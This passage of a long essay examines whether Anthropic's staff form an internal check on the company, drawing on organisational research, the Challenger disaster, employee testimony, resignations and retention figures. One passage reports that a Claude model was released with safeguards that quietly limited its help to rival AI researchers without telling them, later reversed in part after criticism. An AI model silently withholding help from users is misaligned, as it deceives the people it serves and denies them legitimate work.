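Shared commitment can also affect what people are willing to do for their organisation. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, a 2010 paper by the management researchers Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell, reports two surveys of working adults on "unethical pro-organizational behavior". The term means wrongdoing meant to benefit one's employer, such as hiding damaging information from the public.

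Researchers expected employees who identified strongly with their organisation to be more willing to act unethically on its behalf. They found that strong identification went with more unethical behaviour only among people who firmly believed that one should return favours. The researchers suggest that such employees may also expect the organisation to reward them later.

Anthropic has given its employees interesting work, its leaders' trust and shares now worth a fortune. Someone who feels indebted for this might soften an embarrassing report without being asked. But the surveys measured attachment to an employer, not to a cause such as AI safety. They also relied on self-reports, and some people probably don't admit to such behavior.

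Isabel de Bruin Cardoso and her colleagues study charities and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs), where the mission itself is moral. In *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior*, they describe an "NGO halo effect", in which people exaggerate the goodness of an organisation's mission, values and staff. They identify three ways this leads to wrongdoing. People may excuse a harmful act because it serves the cause. They may feel morally superior and think ordinary rules don't apply to them. Or they may naively fail to look for misconduct because they can't imagine good people committing it.

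Naivety is the easiest of these to overlook because it feels like trust. At a company that asks staff to assume good intentions, naivety could mean that nobody checks expenses or asks why a safety test finished early.

This research draws on the experience of people in the sector. It shows how a halo could cause misconduct but not how often it does. Scandals at charities may be more shocking than those at banks without being more common.

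### The engineers who objected to Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed to contain hot gas. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned that this might happen. Freezing weather was forecast and the rubber stiffened in the cold, so the engineers wanted NASA to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

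NASA managers challenged this advice in a conference call. The engineers had little data, and one of the warmer flights had also come back with signs of leaking gas. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. Two engineers kept arguing, but a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch.

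Several researchers have explained this as groupthink, using the presidential commission's report on the accident. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer found 88 statements in it that bore on Janis's theory, and twice as many supported groupthink as contradicted it. The proportion of supporting statements rose during the last 24 hours before the launch. But other findings Esser reviews show that the diagnosis depends heavily on the reader. Gregory Moorhead and two colleagues found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the commission's report. Esser found five in his own later analysis, and belief in the group's own morality was among those he did not find.

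Groupthink also doesn't fit the conference call well. The call included 34 people from two organisations in three places, and the best-informed of them objected loudly. The theory may better describe the managers' private discussion.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She thought the important mistakes had happened years before the launch. In 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found damage to an O-ring that the design did not allow for. They analysed it, decided the risk was acceptable and kept flying. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people depart from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

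A run of successes is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. Even if each flight had a one in twenty chance of disaster, there would have been a 29% chance of getting through the first 24 safely (0.95²⁴). So people could easily have become comfortable with a risk they would not have accepted at the start.

In Vaughan's account, managers followed NASA's procedures, which favoured numbers over an engineer's instinct, and the engineers didn't have enough numbers. Some of those who objected had helped to approve the earlier damage as acceptable, which made their new alarm harder to justify. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone being afraid, dishonest or especially fond of their colleagues.

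The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem was groupthink, NASA needed a better meeting, perhaps with an impartial chair and the engineers present for the final decision. If Vaughan is right, a better meeting would have helped less, because everyone's standards had already slipped. Somebody would have needed to object in 1981, when the danger seemed small and objecting would have looked fussy.

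The case fits neither side's argument about Anthropic's hiring well. The engineers cared, understood the danger and spoke up, as supporters of hiring believers would hope, but they lacked the power to stop the launch, and it went ahead. They also weren't in an echo chamber that night, so the case doesn't illustrate the critics' worry either.

Thiokol's engineers also faced a reversed burden of proof. A contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. Anthropic once committed to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, which put the burden on those who wanted to continue. The company has since dropped that commitment, so a worried employee with little data may now be in much the same position as the engineers.

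Vaughan's theory also suggests judging Anthropic's looser safety rules, which Amodei has defended as necessary flexibility, by why the company relaxed them. Relaxing a rule is ordinary learning if researchers tested a danger and found it smaller than they had feared, but it repeats NASA's mistake if the company did so because earlier models had caused no catastrophe.

### From three students to an AI company

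Nobody seems to have published a study that measures groupthink, one-sided reading or the treatment of dissent inside an AI company. In the experiments, groups of three people who had usually just met worked on tasks for an hour or two and earned a few euros. Anthropic's employees work together for years and have reputations and large shareholdings to protect. This could make them more careful than students, or more reluctant to hear bad news. The results from the Dutch boards suggest that experience does not eliminate these problems.

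A bigger difference is that a hidden profile has a correct answer, and the group already has all the facts it needs to find it. Some decisions at Anthropic are like this. One team may know that a safeguard fails in certain languages, another that a customer is about to use the model in those languages, and a third that the release date could move. If they all assume that the release is fine, they may never put these facts together. The experiments are most relevant to decisions like these, and they suggest that including someone who disagrees would help, even if that person's reason is poor.

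The race to the top is a different kind of problem because employees can't settle it by sharing what they know. Even together, they don't know whether the world would be safer without Anthropic. Disagreement could still lead them to look for evidence outside the company, as the experiments on reading suggest, but no experiment shows that they would then reach the right answer.

That part of the research would be fairly easy to repeat at Anthropic. A researcher could ask small teams whether rivals follow the company's safety practices, offer them ten articles, five on each side, and count how many they chose from each side. The result would be more informative if teams at Google or OpenAI did the same exercise about their own companies' strategies, because teams at any company might make one-sided choices.

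## What happens to disagreement inside Anthropic?

Until someone runs an experiment like that at Anthropic, the best evidence is testimony. A manager has praised the company's openness in an interview, a former employee has published a memoir, and others have talked to reporters anonymously. They worked there in different years and very different jobs, and some have a reason to flatter or disparage the company. Even so, several of them agree that staff can argue with their leaders, though there is much less evidence about what happens afterward.

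### Arguing with Dario

Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, gives the most enthusiastic account. In an April 2026 interview for Lenny's Newsletter, *Head of Growth (Anthropic)*, he said everyone at the company has a "notebook channel" on Slack, a sort of internal Twitter feed where they post their thoughts and colleagues can reply. After one company-wide meeting, he said, someone who disliked how Dario Amodei had put something said so in Amodei's channel, which "sparked a whole big debate". Avasare said the company encourages people to challenge its leaders publicly like this.

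Objecting in public matters because employees who keep quiet, thinking nobody shares their doubts, will learn otherwise when a colleague speaks up in front of everyone. But Avasare's only example was an objection to how Amodei had said something, and he didn't mention whether anything changed afterwards. He was also a manager talking about his employer, on a podcast whose host discloses that he may invest in the companies he discusses. In Avasare's favour, before he joined he knew nobody at Anthropic and doubted that it was as serious about its mission as it claimed.

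Leaders use the same channels to spread their own views. Avasare told Lenny's Newsletter that when a company is hiring fast, a notebook can "scale your beliefs and views" and prevent "drift". He had recently posted about being comfortable leaving money on the table, and the new engineers on his team had all seen it. In that case, spreading a leader's belief probably helped the mission. But by drift he meant newcomers straying from the leaders' strategy. A channel that is good at preventing that may do nothing about leaders straying from the mission, which an internal check has to catch.

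Claude reads some of this material too. According to Avasare, some onboarding documents include a request to check with a named person before editing them, because Claude relies on them. The Information's August 2026 report, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, says employees depend heavily on Claude to make decisions. An employee who asks Claude for a second opinion on the company's plans may therefore get back a version of what managers wrote. Claude might also raise an objection that none of the employee's colleagues would, and outsiders can't tell which happens more often.

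When someone on Avasare's team proposes an experiment on users that crosses a red line, such as one that compromises safety, he refuses. If he merely dislikes the idea, the person can run it and show him the results, so a junior employee can overrule his taste. The results have to be very good if the idea makes him cringe. But nobody can test the race to the top with an experiment, so staff who doubt it have to rely on argument.

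### Beliefs that go without saying

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic, including several current and former employees, for its November 2026 report on the company's culture. In the passages that Slashdot reproduces, the reporters write that Amodei's essays, memos and twice-monthly talks have established beliefs that people there treat as "obvious, urgent and righteous". Their three examples are that superhuman AI is bound to arrive, that the US has to hold back China's progress in AI, and that Claude may be conscious.

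The belief about Claude's consciousness is hedged, and it matters less than the other two because the case for building frontier models doesn't depend on it. If superhuman AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, the company would lose influence by stopping and prevent nothing. China is a rival that might carry on even if every American company stopped. Someone who takes both points as obvious has accepted most of the strategy belief before any debate about it.

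A dozen or so interviews can't show how many of the 5,000 staff think this way. People can also treat a belief as obvious because they argued about it for years and got tired of the subject, not because they never questioned it.

A former employee who left in 2026 told the Post that a pervasive idea at Anthropic is "We're going to put on our capes" and be the responsible ones. In this person's account, the reasoning is that because Anthropic is responsible, it is also responsible for Anthropic to acquire more power. This closely resembles the belief in a group's own morality that Irving Janis listed as a symptom of groupthink. But this is one person's summary of thousands of colleagues, and readers don't know the circumstances in which that person left.

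The former employee asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation from the company. Avasare's account could also be accurate, even though the two seem to conflict. An employee may feel safe contradicting Amodei on Slack and still be afraid to talk to a newspaper.

Amodei answers the charge of indoctrination by saying that his talks are unusually honest. On a podcast in February 2026, he said he wants a reputation for telling staff the truth, acknowledging problems and avoiding the defensive "corpo speak" that companies often need in public (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) traces the habit to the company's early days, when Amodei discussed his thoughts openly on Slack and trusted employees to keep them confidential.

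Under this arrangement, staff hear a great deal that they can't repeat. An outside expert who could spot the weak step in one of Amodei's memos therefore never reads it, and only people who already work for him can correct him. The arrangement is also getting harder to maintain, because Anthropic is now so large and powerful that a leaked remark by its chief executive can do real damage.

### How "cultish" is the devotion?

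In an undated newsletter for The Information, Stephanie Palazzolo writes that Anthropic's staff are perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any AI developer's, and that some researchers, whom she doesn't name, call them "cultish". She suggests that the reasons may include Amodei's talks, which she thinks have religious overtones, and the executives' public warnings about superintelligence. Many AI researchers work for Anthropic's competitors and might enjoy describing it this way, but an Anthropic hiring manager has also joked about a "cult".

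The Information's longer report in August 2026 describes a "bunkerlike mentality" that confuses outsiders but makes employees intensely loyal. Few people close to the company could name anyone with a notable influence on Amodei besides his six co-founders and his wife, Camilla Clark. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of the report, quotes an investor who considered him more of a religious leader than a chief executive. Other investors complained that he didn't listen even to veterans of the technology industry.

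Investors who have seen Amodei ignore their advice have a motive to call him a zealot, and his stubbornness may sometimes serve the mission. At a private meeting with investors and advisers, someone suggested a publicity campaign about the good AI could do, such as discovering drugs. Amodei refused on the spot because he thought the question was more existential this time. His refusal should reassure people who worry that shareholders will corrupt Anthropic. But if he really takes advice from only about seven people, an employee with a good objection may have to persuade one of them first.

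Amodei's staff don't seem to revere him. According to 凤凰网, some of them joke that he has "Sama derangement syndrome", after the nickname of OpenAI's Sam Altman. "Cultish" describes how devoted people seem, but an internal check depends on what they do when they think Amodei is wrong. Dominic Packer's research suggests that devoted members sometimes object more than others do.

### Losing every argument

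Ivan Vendrov's memoir is the most detailed account of that experience. It covers October 2022 to May 2023. He had a junior role, and Anthropic had about forty people when he started. He wrote the memoir mostly from memory, published it in October 2026, and gives the gist of conversations instead of exact words. Intense moments are overrepresented, partly because he remembers them best and partly because describing them doesn't break the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He asks readers not to treat the memoir as a description of what Anthropic is like, and says he has very little idea what happens there now.

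By November 2022, Vendrov had lost some of his motivation. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would put AI to good use, but found that his superiors had already made most of the decisions. The company was automating customer support to bring in revenue, so that it could raise more money and train bigger models. He also doubted that its main approach to alignment, training language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, would scale.

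But he had reasons to distrust his own judgement. His colleagues were brilliant, the leaders were "very responsive to criticism", and he knew he tended to like his own grand theories too much. "I swallow my doubts," he writes. In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic. He agreed, and he felt the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments. He decided he had to work harder and find stronger evidence.

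Vendrov seems to have raised his objections, and people took them seriously enough to answer them well. Nobody in this part of the account silenced anyone. This also differs from self-censorship as psychologists usually describe it, because he came to doubt his view instead of just hiding it.

Losing an argument is some evidence that you are mistaken, but the outcome also depends on who you are arguing with. A co-founder who has defended the strategy to investors, recruits and critics will have a good answer to most of what a new employee can think of, whether or not the strategy is sound, and also knows things the employee doesn't. Vendrov had also taken on the burden of proof. The company would carry on unless he could refute the plan, so an inconclusive argument counted as a loss for him.

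The dull commercial work he complained about helped pay for Anthropic's rise to the frontier, so his colleagues could say they were right that the strategy required it. His worry about alignment looks better founded, since Evan Hubinger admitted in 2026 that the company still had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

Other scenes in the memoir show smaller disagreements. Someone said at lunch, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A teammate of Vendrov's replied that some of them were there because the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and they moved on. The teammate suffered no harm, but nobody was curious enough to ask a question. When Vendrov told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours to fit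 in both.

Vendrov's strangest worry was about Claude's personality. A stranger on Twitter had asked why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their models the character of a "traumatized bureaucrat". Vendrov thought it was because corporate customers and governments want that. Lying awake at 2 a.m., he messaged the stranger, who rang him and later sent him to a friend. The friend said he knew the co-founder who had persuaded Vendrov to join Anthropic and didn't trust that co-founder at all. Afterwards, Vendrov considered reporting the conversation to Anthropic's security team, but decided he hadn't shared anything confidential.

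Vendrov lost every argument inside Anthropic and had to watch what he said to people outside it. He had good reason to be careful, since an FBI agent had spoken to the staff about foreign spies. But security rules meant to guard against spies can also make it awkward for an employee to get a second opinion from someone who doesn't share the company's assumptions.

### When the explanation makes sense

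Vendrov's experience bears on a wider worry about how Anthropic's leaders explain their decisions to staff. In 2025 an outside critic posted a long list of the company's alleged failings on the forum LessWrong. One commenter, trying to simplify the argument, wrote that Anthropic had done several things that looked bad from outside, such as advancing the AI frontier and taking investment from Gulf states. The commenter added that its leaders had most likely given employees a sensible explanation for each, and that the employees had believed them.

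The commenter thought these explanations might be honest or might be a cover for leaders who had given up the mission. The commenter's view was that employees should keep both possibilities in mind and plan what they would do if the worse one were true.

This was an outsider's guess about what employees had heard. The critic objected that it misrepresented his view, and the commenter added a note saying so. The argument is still useful because leaders who are pursuing the mission and leaders who have abandoned it would both offer sensible explanations, so employees can learn very little from hearing one about which kind of leader they have.

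Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who replied, thought honest bias and ordinary mistakes were much more likely than deception. But even honest mistakes are a concern, because the chance of at least one grows with the number of decisions. Suppose Anthropic's leaders have explained six disputed decisions, and an employee thinks each explanation has an 80% chance of being right. The employee would defend any one of the decisions if asked, but if the mistakes are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one explanation is wrong (1 − 0.8⁶).

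If the danger is deception, the explanations are either all good or all bad. The employee might then have an 80% chance of being right about all six and a 20% chance of being wrong about all six. Errors are less likely than under honest bias, but much worse. Thomas thinks honest bias is more likely, and in that case staff should expect some bad explanations and look for them.

Thomas seems to accept this. He wrote that failures of this sort will obviously happen to some degree, and he invited outside critics to help find them and suggest changes to the company's culture that would reduce them. The critic replied that Thomas's account was closer to his own picture than the commenter's was, but he drew a different lesson. He hoped people would trust Amodei and Jack Clark, another co-founder, a bit less, and would push for governance that works even if the leaders aren't trustworthy.

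### What the staff agree about

Anthropic has published some evidence of how alike its employees think. In August 2026, it asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

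Two of the Anthropic respondents picked at random would give the same answer about 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²), compared with about 52% for two members of the public, which is barely above the 50% expected if they answered by coin toss.

The other forecasts differ just as widely.

| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| **Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030** | 91% | 39% |
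| **Think AI could do four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030** | Over half | 5% of workers |
| **Say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI** | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| **US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers** | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The likeness may have an innocent explanation. As the third row shows, Anthropic's staff already get much more out of AI than other people do, so they may expect more of it because they have better evidence. Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to reason about jobs in much the same way, but from different experiences of what AI can do.

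But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and they then work with colleagues who expect it too. One survey can't separate these causes. Only about a quarter of the company responded, and the rest may think differently.

More importantly, these are forecasts about AI, and none of the study's main findings concerns whether Anthropic should be building it. Nolan reported that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day the company went public. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement. People rarely demand a ban on something they think is decades away, so many of the protesters probably shared the staff's forecast but drew the opposite conclusion. One of the protesters was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic two months earlier.

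Shared forecasts can still affect the strategy. The faster people expect AI to improve, the less they expect from new laws and treaties, and the more attractive it is to have a careful company at the frontier now. If the staff are wrong about the pace, most of them are wrong in the same direction, and few colleagues will be in a position to notice.

### A recruit who thinks nobody has an adequate plan

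Joe Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic is the best evidence that its staff don't all agree about strategy. He took the job mainly to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave, a task he thought suited a philosopher. He had also written about frontier AI from a distance for years and wanted to see how companies develop it. He wasn't certain that Anthropic was the right place for him, or that this was the right task. He acknowledged that the worst dangers may come from AIs that disobey their instructions, and that better instructions wouldn't help much then.

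He was much more certain about the danger. He wrote that no company, Anthropic included, has a plan for building superintelligence that reduces the risk of catastrophe to a level a prudent civilisation would accept. As he sees it, the current plan is either to get lucky or to get AIs to solve the problem for us. He thinks medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk, and that the only good reason to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it anyway. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

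Anthropic's communications staff saw the post before he published it, and the company hired him anyway. It also agreed that he could write freely about AI as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He needs approval only when writing about his work there. A company that wanted only agreement would be unlikely to accept these terms.

One recruit's case is limited evidence. Carlsmith believed he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic leader or employee, and he was already well known, which must have made it easier to negotiate. He also wrote the post before his first day, so it is evidence about whom Anthropic will hire, not about what happens to their opinions afterwards.

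He expected an AI company to be a "maybe-echo-chamber-y" environment and planned to stay in touch with people who held other views. But he would not promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because they might be right. He also worried that Anthropic was hiring too many of the field's safety researchers, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He admitted that by joining he was adding to the problem.

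Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but his decision to work there doesn't depend on it. He knows people who he thinks do valuable safety work at organisations that are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. An employee who reasons like this could stop believing in Anthropic's strategy altogether and still have a good reason to stay. Such employees might be the sceptics Anthropic needs as an internal check, or they might quietly get on with their own projects while thinking the company is a mistake.

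Some of his colleagues have gone further in public. In the comments on his post, a reader mentioned that several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Carlsmith hadn't signed because he was unsure about requiring public support, but he said he might. Another reader said that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his views but that the company's lobbying didn't appear to reflect them, and suggested that those employees raise this with the policy team.

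### Leaving policy to the policy team

According to an earlier complaint in another online exchange, technical staff rarely do this. The exchange apparently took place in 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047, an AI safety bill. A former Anthropic researcher had defended the company, and someone asked how much employees knew about its policy work. The researcher said he had heard only "various bits of gossip". He had been somewhat sad to hear Clark and Amodei suggest publicly that it was too early to regulate AI, but he added that policy was not his area and he wasn't confident in his opinion.

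One critic replied that this attitude was reasonable for any one researcher but bad for all of them to share. People had once expected that if Anthropic went badly wrong, many of its technical staff would notice and resign or speak out. That can't happen if they don't know what the company tells legislators, and those who hear something worrying decide that policy is complicated and defer to Clark and Amodei. Although Anthropic has thousands of employees, no more of them would then be checking its lobbying than doing it.

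Another critic went further, reporting that a surprising number of people at respected AI policy organisations thought Anthropic's policy work mostly did harm, while its own employees kept assuming it was good. The former researcher had bet that Anthropic would push for more of the policies he favoured than any other AI company, but this critic thought any difference was tiny. Anthropic later supported California's SB 53, which counts in the researcher's favour. It also counts against the critic's claim that the company had opposed every proposal to regulate AI, at least if that claim is read as a prediction.

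The evidence for widespread deference is thin, consisting of one former employee's modest remarks and two critics' impressions. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, made a similar remark in an interview. Asked when an AI company should stop, he said he would personally refuse to take part if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell whether it was dangerous, the decision would depend on what a pause would achieve. To find that out, he said, "I would ask my policy team."

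That is a sensible answer, because whether other companies and governments would respond to a pause is a political question. The race to the top also depends on how they would respond. If technical staff leave that question to the policy team and the leaders, the people best able to judge how dangerous a model is have handed over half of the decision about whether to build it.

Anthropic's admitted mistakes fit this pattern. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled three items on Nathan Calvin's list better, and all three were policy or communications work, where technical staff reportedly ask the fewest questions. But Amodei may simply have conceded the easiest points, since it is much easier for a chief executive to express regret about a letter than about a data centre.

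### Being heard and changing a decision

Anthropic's leaders can listen to an objection, answer it at length and still do what they had planned. The clearest recent case of the company changing its mind is from June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that could limit the model's help to rival AI researchers without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported that hiding the limits "touched a nerve" among researchers.

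Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the approach "shockingly hostile". Will Brown, of the start-up Prime Intellect, said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, much the same attitude the former employee described with the image of capes. The Decoder reported that Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make any such measures visible to users in future.

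This looks like what an echo chamber would produce. The company made a decision that many outsiders immediately thought was wrong, and it gave way after they complained in public. Even then, it reversed only part of the decision, promising to make its restrictions visible but not to remove them. But employees may have objected before the release and been overruled, or joined in once the backlash started and helped persuade the company to change course. A company wouldn't normally mention either in an apology to the press.

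Amodei seems to welcome this sort of pressure. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that "something would be wrong" if companies of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. The remark suggests that he doesn't think his own staff's scrutiny is enough.

Public examples of an employee's objection changing a major decision are hard to find. Thomas has mentioned that he argues internally for things that would cost Anthropic money, but not how often he succeeds. Some successes must go unreported, because an employee who talks a manager out of a bad idea has little reason to publicize it and may have signed an agreement not to. People who lost their arguments and left have a grievance to air, so their accounts are more likely to become public.

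That bias doesn't explain Avasare's interview. He had good reason to make the company's openness sound effective, and the best example would have been a decision that Amodei reversed because an employee objected. Instead he described a debate about something Amodei had said. Confidentiality may have limited his choice of examples, since the most impressive reversal would probably involve a model or deal that Anthropic never announced.

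## What do resignations, and the money at stake, reveal?

Employees who can't change a decision from inside can resign, as Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. A resignation shows how strongly one person objects, but it is less clear what it shows about the thousands who stay.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from an enormous amount of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later, the blogger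 paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn.

Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He argued that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

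Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He added that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

So Coxon was rejecting the strategy belief, not accusing Anthropic's leaders of drifting from the mission. He would have had the same complaint about a company that kept all its safety rules. He had presumably passed the culture interview earlier in 2026, so the interview doesn't keep out everyone who might turn against the strategy. But he had spent most of his career at OpenAI, and four months at Anthropic is too short to show what years among like-minded colleagues do to someone's judgement. It would help to know whether he tried to change anything before he left.

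Coxon also gave up money, because Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their equity and he left two months short. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. This answers the common suspicion that AI researchers talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which could rise in value if a rival suffers, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, and the slowdown he wants would presumably hurt its shares too.

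Coxon left the industry and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". In November he spoke to the demonstrators outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit and gained far more voice than an employee of four months would normally have, though he used it to address the public rather than his managers.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

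Within a day, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He wrote that people at Anthropic really do believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. In the same post, he admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, he wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

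Hubinger and Marks confirmed what Coxon had said about the danger, which is the mission belief. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best", which is hard to square with Coxon's view that it was acting irresponsibly. Dario Amodei similarly said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then, as paddo notes, published a plan to keep building. paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts.

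Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon, who had also written that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Hubinger, however, wrote openly about the danger in his post when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which is good evidence that staff can speak freely about it.

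Hubinger's post is weaker evidence that employees can speak freely about the strategy, because the chief executive largely agreed with it. A serving manager saying publicly that Anthropic should not train its next model would be a harder test. The closest thing so far is a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers at Anthropic, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Their request is bolder than anything in Hubinger's post, but someone who holds the strategy belief can sign the letter comfortably, since tools that slow every company down don't require Anthropic to give up its lead.

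Being free to speak is also different from being able to change what the company does. Anthropic carried on after Hubinger's admission. In late November it announced a delay to training its next model, but it is unclear whether the September posts influenced that decision. Hubinger may have more influence in private. As head of alignment science, he could perhaps hold up a release by refusing to call it safe, but his post doesn't show whether he has ever done so.

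### What Mrinank Sharma's letter alleges

Seven months before Coxon, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he had led the safeguards research team. He posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X, and news reports focused on the sentence "The world is in peril." *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprints the whole letter, which is much gentler than the headlines.

Sharma wrote that the peril came from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just from AI or bioweapons. He praised his colleagues' kindness and their willingness "to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good". He said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic and now hoped to write, practise "courageous speech" and perhaps study poetry.

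Sharma's only criticism of the company comes in a passage about how hard it is to "let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in broader society and within the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't say what the pressures were or whether Anthropic had given in to them, and he named no decision, person or broken rule. He could have meant a launch that went ahead too early, or an ordinary struggle to find time for important work. He may have been holding back, as people usually do in farewell letters.

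Some reports made the charge more specific than Sharma did. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) attributes the pressures to "the safety team", although he wrote about the organisation as a whole. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in the same week, objected to a particular policy. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* quotes her argument that advertising built on people's private conversations with ChatGPT could be used to manipulate them. OpenAI's managers could have responded to Hitzig by changing that policy, whereas Sharma named nothing definite that Anthropic's managers could change.

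Sharma wrote in his letter that he was especially proud of recent efforts "to help us live our values via internal transparency mechanisms". He didn't describe the mechanisms, but he evidently thought the company needed more than good intentions, and he left soon after working on them.

Other departures in early 2026 are weaker evidence about the strategy. Dylan Scandinaro, an AI safety researcher, went to OpenAI as its head of preparedness, warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI. He seems to have kept his belief in the mission when he joined the rival that Anthropic's founders had left. Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur said they were leaving to "start something new". Counting Shaya Zarkesh, who quit in about August, six named people left within the year. Coxon and Zarkesh rejected the strategy, Sharma's reasons are ambiguous, and the other three announced new jobs or projects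 without criticising Anthropic in the remarks Hawley quotes.

### How many people leave?

Six people out of thousands is very few, and the available figures suggest that Anthropic retains its staff well. The best-known figure comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which tracks careers using a database of about 650 million professionals. It found that Anthropic had kept 80% of its recruits for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

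The retention figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic had only about forty employees in October 2022. If the figure is based on 50 recruits, a hypothetical number, one more departure would have lowered Anthropic's retention to DeepMind's 78%. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warns that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI difficult to assess. The figure also excludes most of today's employees, who joined long after early 2023.

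SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) still concludes from this rate that mission alignment "isn't just a hiring filter; it's a retention strategy", and that most employees stay because they believe in what they are building. The firm produced the article with Nick Lewis, a head of recruiting at Anthropic, who had an interest in making the company attractive. The article cites no survey of why people stay. DeepMind kept almost as many of its recruits, and its appeal in those years was largely the freedom to do open-ended research, so belief in a mission is not the only thing that can keep employees at a company.

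Losing 20% of recruits in two years is about 11% a year. SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%, though it gives no new retention figure for Anthropic. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because new recruits usually leave more often than settled staff. Even so, 80% retention looks good but not astonishing.

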